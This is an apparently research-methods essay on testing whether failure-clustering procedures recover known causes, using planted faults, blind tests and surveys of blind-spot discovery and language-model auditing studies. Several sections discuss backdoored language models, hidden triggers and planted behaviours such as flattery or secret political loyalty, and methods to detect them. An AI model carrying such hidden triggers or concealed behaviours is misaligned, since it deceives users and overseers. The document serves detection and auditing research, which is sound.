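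An intervention can provide evidence about a failure's cause without being a useful repair. When Ait Hou and colleagues reversed a component of Qwen, they gained some evidence about the cause of its counting errors, but the change broke more answers than it fixed. Knowing the mechanism may not help with sorting failures either. If investigators can only tell which mechanism produced a failure by intervening and seeing whether the answer changes, they have already tried the remedy by the time they know the category.

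## Trying the whole procedure on failures with known causes

To measure how often the whole procedure invents a category of failure or misses one, an investigator has to run it on failures whose true causes are known. The procedure runs from looking for separate groups to predicting which repairs work, and simulating data from a single group gives an error rate for only the first test. The later tests also produce errors, and they leave the investigator free to change the layer, drop failures that don't fit, or strengthen an intervention.

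Testing models with known faults would help to interpret the link that *ProbeLLM* found between a model's error rate and its number of clusters. Suppose someone trained the same three faults into every model and varied only how often they occurred. If the number of clusters still rose with the error rate, a greater variety of faults could not be the cause.

### Planting faults and testing blind

In a blind test, one team trains two faults into a model. The model might leave out the last item whenever it adds up a list, and date every nineteenth-century event ten years too late. The team uses only questions that the model answered correctly before this training, to exclude ordinary mistakes. A second team, which doesn't know what the faults are or how many there are, runs the full sequence of tests and reports the categories it finds. The first team compares these categories with the faults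 it trained in.

Two faults trained separately may still share a mechanism. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) added new triggers (inputs that set off a planted behaviour) to a model that already had one. In a t-SNE plot of the final layer, prompts with the new triggers lay close to prompts with the original one instead of forming their own groups. The triggers may share a mechanism, or they may only lead to similar outputs, which would also bring the activations together in the final layer. To check, the first team can train each fault as an adapter, a small set of added weights that it can switch off. If switching off either adapter removes only that adapter's fault, the causes are separate.

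The second team should also receive models with only one planted fault, again without being told the number of faults. These models should be difficult cases. For example, the fault that drops the last item could occur in both restaurant bills and chemistry tables, because the difference in topic would probably lead a clustering algorithm to separate the failures. If the team reports two kinds of failure in such a model, it has made a false split.

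### A worked example

Suppose fault A causes 200 failures and fault B causes 50, and the second team reports two clusters.

| | Caused by A | Caused by B |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 180 | 10 |
| Cluster 2 | 20 | 40 |

Precision is the share of a cluster's members that have the right cause. Recall is the share of a fault's failures that the cluster contains.

- Cluster 1, matched with fault A: precision 180/190 = 95%, recall 180/200 = 90%
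- Cluster 2, matched with fault B: precision 40/60 = 67%, recall 40/50 = 80%

Overall, 88% of the failures are in the right cluster, but putting all 250 into one cluster would score 80% while missing fault B completely. The adjusted Rand index separates the two results better, at 0.53 for the team's clusters and 0 for the single cluster.

The low precision of cluster 2 would also affect the later tests. A repair that corrects 90% of B's failures and none of A's would correct only 36 of the cluster's 60 failures, or 60%.

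The team measures the false-split rate on the models with one fault. If it examines 40 of them and reports two or more categories for six of them, the rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 29%. A small trial can't show that false splits are rare, because even with none in 20 models, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

The chance that a report of two categories is correct also depends on how common models with two faults are. Suppose the procedure reports two categories in 60% of models with two faults and in 15% of models with one. If half of all models have two faults and the rest have one, a report of two categories is correct 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15) = 80% of the time. If only one model in ten has two faults, it is correct 0.06/(0.06 + 0.135) ≈ 31% of the time.

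### How a source tag gave away an image classifier

Researchers have tested related methods on image classifiers for longer than on language models. An early and influential example, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), studied a classifier with a fault that nobody had planted. The classifier was trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For each picture, the researchers traced the classifier's decision back to the pixels to produce a heatmap of the areas that influenced it. They then clustered the heatmaps, which grouped the pictures by how the classifier had reached its decisions rather than by how they looked.

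Clustering identified four strategies for classifying pictures of horses. In one cluster, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings. In the remaining two, it relied on a source tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. One of these two clusters contained portrait-format pictures and the other landscape-format ones. If the aim is to count causes, this looks like a false split, because the same tag explains both.

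Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the cause by editing pictures. Removing the tag from a horse picture made the classifier much less confident in the label "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

The researchers had already noticed the tag while inspecting individual heatmaps by hand, but clustering revealed another fault that they had missed. A neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding added at the edges to make the pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

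### Searching for groups of errors

Later work on image classifiers looked for slices, which are groups of inputs that share a recognisable property and on which a model does badly. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) searched a model's final-layer activations for regions with a high average error. Its method finds one region, reduces the weight of the errors there, and searches again, rather than dividing up all the data. To avoid picking out a handful of extreme errors, the method requires each region to cover a minimum share of the data, usually 2% for images and 5% for other data.

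In a model that classified product reviews as positive or negative, the first region consisted of Spanish reviews, which the model consistently labeled negative because it had learned only from English. Results for a question-answering dataset and for chest X-rays were more ambiguous. d'Eon and colleagues judged the regions by inspecting them, so they could not tell how many weaknesses the method had missed.

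In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) measured this by building 1,235 test cases with known slices. They made models do badly on a slice by including few examples of it in the training data, giving some of its examples wrong labels, or letting the model rely on a misleading correlation. In some cases they simulated the model's errors instead of training a model. Their method, also called Domino, groups images using their content, correct labels and the model's predictions together. It identified 36% of the known slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

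They also compared grouping photographs by the trained classifier's own activations with grouping them by vectors from separate, general-purpose image models. Among the ten images most strongly assigned to a group, the share that belonged to the known slice was nearly 15 percentage points lower with the classifier's own activations. The gap was much smaller when the errors came from a misleading correlation, probably because a model that relies on a property has to represent it. If a model fails because it never learned a distinction, its activations may not contain that distinction.

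### Blind spots in drawings of squares

Classifiers trained on photographs can have weaknesses that the researchers did not intend, so a group that matches no known slice isn't necessarily a mistake. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, avoided this problem with a benchmark of artificial images called SpotCheck. They trained classifiers to say whether a picture contained a square, but deliberately mislabelled every training picture that had a certain combination of features, such as an orange striped square with text on a speckled background. Each classifier had one to three of these blind spots, with accuracy near zero inside them and about 99% elsewhere.

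The researchers also introduced PlaneSpot, which is close to the method in the opening case. It takes the classifier's activations just before the output, reduces them to two dimensions, adds the classifier's confidence and clusters the result. They compared it with Domino, Spotlight and Barlow, a method based on decision trees. To decide whether a method had found a blind spot, they took the groups in which at least 80% of the images belonged to that blind spot. The blind spot counted as found if those groups together contained at least 80% of its images. For photographs, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

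| Method | Blind spots found, artificial images | False discoveries, artificial images | Blind spots found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The false-discovery figures exclude classifiers in which a method found nothing. The researchers could not calculate these figures for photographs because they did not know all of the classifiers' weaknesses there.

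All four methods found a smaller share of the blind spots when a classifier had more of them. Much of the trouble came from merging separate blind spots. Among the blind spots that PlaneSpot missed, an average of 57% of the images were in groups that combined several. Plumb and colleagues examined ten of the worst cases, and in eight the blind spots were visibly separate. In those eight, the clustering algorithm had failed to use a distinction that was present in the activations.

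These results do not include a false-split rate. If a method divides one blind spot into "zebras with people" and "zebras without people", SpotCheck gives full credit because a user could merge the two. That is sensible for finding weaknesses, but not for counting causes. The more recent *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a score that may favour many small groups over a few large ones, and defends this as a way to reveal narrower failures inside a known slice. Some of those narrower groups may be real, but we can't identify which ones using a score that rewards splitting.

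According to *HiBug2* (2025), early methods clustered the errors and then looked for a description of each cluster, whereas newer ones first label each image with attributes and then group by those. This makes the groups easier to name, but they can only be based on attributes that the labelling model provides.

### Whether people name the groups correctly

People can still give a correct cluster the wrong name. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that detected objects in photographs. The students saw groups of images from Domino, PlaneSpot, or a random sample of the model's errors. For each of 60 groups, three students described where they thought the model did badly, which gave 180 hypotheses.

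The researchers then collected images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that type of object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the hypotheses.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

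Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. PlaneSpot had done better than Domino on planted blind spots, so that ranking may not hold when people have to interpret natural ones.

How well a description fitted the images in a group hardly predicted whether it was correct (a rank correlation of 0.06). Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% across all the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Both methods look for errors, so they can return the few zebra pictures that a model gets wrong and leave out the many that it gets right. The description "zebras" would then fit every picture in the group but be incorrect, because the model doesn't fail on zebras in general. The decoy test for clusters of activations has the same limitation.

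The students also disagreed with each other. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, and for 30% each student gave a different description. An investigator who names a cluster of language-model failures should therefore ask several people to describe it independently, write new questions that fit each description, and measure how often the model fails on them. In a blind test with planted faults, the first team can also check whether any description identifies the real trigger.

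### Language models with planted quirks

Language models with planted behaviours, often called model organisms, became common in 2025 and 2026. None of the studies described here planted several faults in one model, then clustered the activations from its failures and counted how many faults the clusters recovered. They tested related tasks instead, such as flagging unusual answers or working out what a model had learned.

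Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, came closest to trying the whole procedure on failures with known causes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others. Their detectors learned what normal activations looked like from easy questions with names from the first group. They then tested whether the detectors could tell when the models were following the faulty rule on harder questions with new names.

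One detector fitted two bell-shaped distributions to the activations and repeatedly adjusted both. One distribution started from the normal examples and the other from the unlabelled test examples. This is clustering, but it starts with examples known to be normal. Its average AUC in Mistral was 0.778. The best detector, which looked for directions in which the test data varied unusually, scored 0.936 in Mistral but only 0.791 in Llama. No detector worked well on every task.

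The clustering detector did slightly better on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.801) than on those where it gave a wrong one (0.744). It may have detected the faulty rule, or just the type of name in the prompt. Most tasks were harder with many names than in an earlier version with only "Alice" and "Bob", which suggests that the names had been an easy clue. The experiment aimed to separate one faulty mode from normal answers, so it can't show whether the detector would distinguish two faults.

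In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used a method that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. They trained a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless text, then looked for prompts where the two models' activations still differed. Prompts that contained the trigger, or were close to it in meaning, produced large differences. The method reliably revealed hidden behaviour in the models they tested. A natural next experiment would be to cluster these differences in a model with two planted behaviours.

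*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) trained a feature dictionary to pick out what fine-tuning had changed in a model. It found features related to the planted behaviour in all ten models tested, and steering confirmed that these features affected the behaviour. Older dictionary methods succeeded in four to six of the ten. But the method needs a copy of the model from before the fault appeared, which may not exist for natural failures.

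Results for internal methods were less encouraging on two larger benchmarks. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalty, and had an AI agent look for it. With ordinary chat access, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by generating varied texts for the model to continue, without using its activations. SAEs gave little benefit.

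Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, such as whether to buy a car given its price and colour. An AI agent saw ten decisions and had to predict others. When the models gave no explanation or a misleading one, methods that traced the decision back to the input raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, while SAEs gave no reliable improvement. Their analysis suggests this is because most readouts of the activations mainly reflected which facts were in the question rather than which of them determined the decision. Clusters of activations could have the same problem, so a blind test should also try clustering attributions, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with heatmaps.

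### Whether planted faults are too easy

The main objection to all these tests is that planted faults may be cleaner or more localised than natural ones. The image experiments lend this some support. Plumb and colleagues could reliably create blind spots only by mislabelling every training picture in them. When each picture had a 50% chance of a wrong label, 36 of 50 classifiers learned all the intended blind spots; when the chance was 30%, only five did. Leaving the pictures out of the training data, which is closer to how many natural weaknesses arise, worked in none of the 50.

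The same concern applies to language models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviours and found that the finetuning left clear traces in activation differences. Planting a fault by training on a narrow set of examples can therefore leave a signature that a natural fault would lack. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests that triggers planted during initial training may work through the model's normal circuits, so methods that look for unusual activations could miss them.

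Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how much the planting method matters. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, using seven training methods adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often. The quirks still differed greatly in how easily interpretability tools could detect them. They were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training data or passed them to a second model by training it on the first model's answers. A single score on planted faults is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the researchers planted them.

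Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their planted rules make the test less realistic, but argue that negative results are still informative because a method that struggles in a simple, favourable setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one. This argument holds if the planted case is easier, but it may not be.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the models with quirks and found that planting the quirks had damaged some of the models. The logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to earlier activations, revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). The study covered only three quirks and a few training methods, so the correlation may not be due to knowledge itself. But it shows that a method can fail on a planted fault because the training damaged the model.

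The reply therefore holds for models that are otherwise normal after the faults are planted. Wang and colleagues suggest checking the model's general knowledge, the quality of its conversation, and whether its reasoning and activations still resemble the original's. If a clustering procedure can't separate two faults in a model that passes these checks, there is little reason to trust it on natural failures. Success is much weaker evidence in the procedure's favor, because natural faults may overlap more. False splits may also be more common among natural failures, which vary in more ways than the first team thought to include.

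The investigator can make the planted case gradually harder. Wang and colleagues blend the weights of the altered model with those of the original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original + q × altered

The fault has its full strength at q = 1 and is absent at q = 0. Lowering q generally brings the model closer to its normal state but makes the fault rarer. Running the blind test at several values of q, with the same number of failures each time, would show how recovery and false splits change as the fault weakens.

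Researchers could also test the procedure on natural failures with a known trigger, such as those of GPT-2 small on the "keys" prompts. One team could mix these failures with others from the same task and see whether a second team recovers them as a group. Nobody trained the model to fail this way, so the objection about artificial training doesn't apply. But because only the trigger is known, the test could measure whether the procedure finds the group, not whether it identifies the right mechanism.
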